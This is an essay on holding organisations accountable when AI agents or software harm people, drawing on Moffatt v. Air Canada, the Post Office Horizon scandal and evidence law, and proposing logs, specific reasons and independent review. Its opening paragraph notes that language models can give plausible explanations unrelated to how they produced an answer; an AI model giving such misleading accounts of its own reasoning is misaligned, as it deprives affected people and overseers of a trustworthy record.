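Suppose the woman with the new bank details gives them to the agent, and her next pension payment goes to a stranger. When clerks took such calls, a supervisor could ask the clerk what had happened, but no official has handled her case. The manager who bought the agent can explain the purchase but knows nothing about her call. The agent can generate an explanation, but language models sometimes give plausible reasons that have little to do with how they produced the answer.

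An ombudsman who takes up a caller's complaint needs evidence from outside the system. A paper form would have the account number in her own handwriting. If the office keeps only the AI agent's record, and the agent misheard a digit, she will appear to have given the wrong number.

Since callers cannot punish the office by leaving, any consequences have to come from a forum such as the ombudsman.

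The office may then blame the supplier's software, while the supplier blames the way the office set it up. Outsiders have a similar difficulty working out who contributed what inside a large organisation, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". A forum can get around it by holding the whole organisation responsible. The office would owe the woman her pension whoever made the mistake, and could try to recover the money from the supplier. Bovens thinks it is morally better to judge individuals by what each did, but the woman should not have to wait for that judgement before she is paid.

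The writer Dan Davies calls an arrangement that shields decision-makers in this way an accountability sink. It separates the people who make a decision from the people it harms, so complaints reach only employees who cannot change anything. Working Library's *The Unaccountability Machine* gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff. A guest whose room isn't ready can complain only to the desk clerk, who can offer a voucher but not a room. According to Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. By that standard, a call handler who can only read out the agent's record is not accountable.

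### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But according to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a C$200 coupon.

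Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it thought amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), it held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

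Liability was clear mainly because Moffatt could prove the error without knowing how the chatbot worked. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, and Air Canada's own policy page showed it was wrong. The loss was the difference between two fares. Air Canada was also the only company to hold responsible, since the chatbot was on its site and it made no difference to Moffatt who had built it.

If Moffatt had telephoned and kept no recording, the airline could have disputed what he was told. The ruling does not bind other courts. The chatbot also answered him before ChatGPT was released, so it was probably much simpler than current AI agents. But the ruling's reasoning applies at least as well to a more capable system that a company chooses to offer its customers.

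Later rulings point in a similar direction. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a provisional order against xAI over a false statement its chatbot Grok made about a campaign group's funding. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. The judge reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the screening to it. This reasoning would make it harder for a supplier to avoid responsibility by blaming its customers, but the ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

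These cases concern statements and recommendations, but an AI agent can also act, for example by changing someone's bank details. Most American states have long had laws under which software can act for its owner by forming a binding contract, even if no person reviewed the transaction.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in 1999. It was ordinary software, not AI. Self-employed shopkeepers called sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office required them to use Horizon. Many had put their savings into their shops, so they could stop using it only at great financial cost.

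Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference. Sub-postmasters could look for a mistake in the earlier paper accounts by going back through the entries, but they could not see much of Horizon's underlying data. Helpline staff often told callers that nobody else had the problem. For years, the Post Office also falsely denied that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely.

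In 2015, a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch when the screen froze. Each further press of the Enter key recorded another £8,000. Horizon ended up recording £32,000, which created an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then found more than 100 similar cases over the previous five years.

The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. It also operated the system, claimed to be the victim, investigated the alleged crimes and chose what evidence to give the defence. More than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette. Some had signed accounts they knew were wrong because they had no other way to keep their branches open. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, after she was wrongly convicted of stealing about £74,000.

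The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It concluded that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate. The inquiry also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

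### Courts and the presumption about computers

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 gave defendants some protection. Anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any faults had not affected its output, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Post Office was among those who wanted the rule removed, and the Law Gazette reports the complaint that prosecutions could fail on its "technical requirements". Parliament repealed section 69 on the advice of the Law Commission.

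Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster could in theory provide that evidence, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that they were unlikely to have it without access to the system. The error logs belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Judges often refuse to order disclosure when computer evidence is in dispute, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), so a defendant could need the logs to show why a court should order their release.

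The presumption that a computer was working properly can mislead a court even though computers are right nearly all the time, because prosecutors bring only the accounts that look wrong. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in 1 account out of 10,000. That is about 14 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest sub-postmasters cause another 36, about 28% of the shortfalls are false (14 ÷ 50), even though the software gets 99.99% of accounts right. A court that knows only the 99.99% figure could easily convict innocent people.

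The presumption has survived the scandal so far. In January 2025, the UK government asked for views on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to end the presumption and require courts to be reasonably satisfied that computer evidence was reliable if someone could reasonably challenge it. She withdrew it after discussions with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure, according to Lord Arbuthnot (Hansard).

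The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It approved for consultation only narrow changes meant to improve compliance with existing hearsay law, including a requirement to prove the accuracy of information that people put into a computer. That requirement would probably do little about software that miscounts correct entries. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on October 5, left the hearsay rules unchanged.

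The committee's worry is a good objection to bringing back section 69, since nearly every trial now involves phone records, card payments or camera footage that nobody disputes. It is weaker against Chakrabarti's amendment, which would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged. Arbuthnot also cited the minister's comparison with France, Germany and India, which have stricter rules and working criminal courts.

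AI makes it harder to apply the presumption that a computer was operating properly. A face-recognition system that wrongly matches 1 person in 1,000 may be working as its maker intended even when it identifies the wrong person. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project, distinguishes complex probabilistic AI from systems that follow rules, and proposes that prosecutors should have to show that software evidence is reliable. American rule-makers have considered holding some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for now and described plans for further study.

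### Accountability without exit

Nobody can switch to a different tax authority or criminal court, but democracies can hold both to account through courts, auditors and legislatures. Defenders of public monopolies can reasonably argue that this makes a choice of provider unnecessary. The case of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, gives them some evidence. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions with a single law. Sub-postmasters could not have overturned those convictions by leaving their branches.

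The difficulty is how long this took, what it cost and who had to start it.

| Case | Who brought the challenge | Time to an authoritative answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | One customer | 15 months from the refused refund | Small tribunal fee, which the airline had to repay |
| Horizon | 555 claimants with a litigation funder | 20 years from the system's launch | About £46 million for the claimants |
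| Robodebt, which ended after two test cases | Two recipients with legal-aid lawyers | Over four years from its start | Legal aid |
| US Social Security's waiting times, which an auditor checked | A senator | Less than a year | Nothing for callers |

Moffatt's claim was much simpler than the sub-postmasters', so the lack of an alternative does not fully explain why theirs took longer. The Post Office also had the money to resist for years. Lord Beamish told the Lords that it had spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon (Hansard). Because the government owns the Post Office, taxpayers bore that cost rather than the managers who decided to fight.

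The claimants won in 2019, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of their £57.75 million settlement, leaving them roughly £20,000 each. The government later created more compensation schemes and had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 people by June 2025. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the process as slow and adversarial. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee wanted ministers to clear the remaining claims in one large scheme by the end of the year, and urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, 2026).

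Parliament did not quash most of the convictions until May 2024, more than four years after the High Court's ruling. The main evidence had changed little in the meantime, but a television drama that January had made the scandal hard to ignore. Less famous cases have moved more slowly. The welfare department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters separately, and its review of those cases was still delayed in July 2026 (Computer Weekly, *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, 2026). In March 2026, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program.

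Action against individuals has taken longer still. Two solicitors linked to the Post Office scandal were referred to a disciplinary tribunal on misconduct charges in 2026 (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Two solicitors linked to Post Office scandal charged with misconduct*). The tribunal has yet to decide whether the allegations are true.

Being able to go elsewhere has limits too. Moffatt could have flown with another airline next time, but only the tribunal could get his money back. Choice also helps less if every company uses similar software. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 5% of good customers. If their errors are independent, all three reject the same person about once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). If they all use the same model with the same data, this happens once in 20 cases. Mobley said he had been turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, so having many employers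 to choose from may have helped him little.

People benefit most from an alternative that makes different mistakes. A clerk may make as many errors as an AI agent but is unlikely to make the same ones, and comparing two separate records of a transaction can reveal an error that neither would reveal alone. If some branches had kept a different accounting system, an auditor could have compared their shortfalls with those at Horizon branches within a year or two. Courts and auditors can work even when people can't switch to another system, but they work much faster if someone has kept evidence that the operator doesn't control.

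### Arrangements that would help

People affected by an error should be able to see the system's log. With a full list of entries, the sub-postmaster in Dalmellington could have seen several identical deliveries within minutes of each other. For an AI telephone agent, a useful log would contain the recording, what the software thought the caller said and every change it made to her record. She could then notice a wrong digit without understanding the model. The office may have to withhold some details about fraud checks, but that doesn't justify withholding her own account number. She should also be able to get the log without going to court, since few people would sue over one lost payment.

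Specific reasons help people dispute errors. A claimant who is told only "Our records show that we paid you" has nothing to dispute. If the office instead tells her that it paid an account ending in 382 because the agent recorded that number on May 3, she can reply that her account ends in 392. Robodebt's notices gave no such explanation.

Some laws already require a reviewer who can reverse certain automated decisions. As with random checks, the reviewer has to look beyond the system's own records, here by contacting the woman's bank. The reviewer should also be able to order a search for similar cases.

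If someone gives a specific reason to doubt a figure, the operator should have to prove the figure is right before collecting a debt or stopping a payment. This would cost money, and some people would dispute correct figures to gain time. But an operator with good logs could answer most disputes cheaply, whereas a sub-postmaster without access to the Post Office's logs could not answer its claims however much they spent. Changing only the criminal rules would not be enough, because most disputes over pensions and bank accounts never involve a prosecution. Arbuthnot asked the minister to consider the civil rules as well.

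European lawmakers have adopted part of this approach for defective products. A new EU directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence a court has ordered it to provide, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a woman whose pension went to the wrong account.
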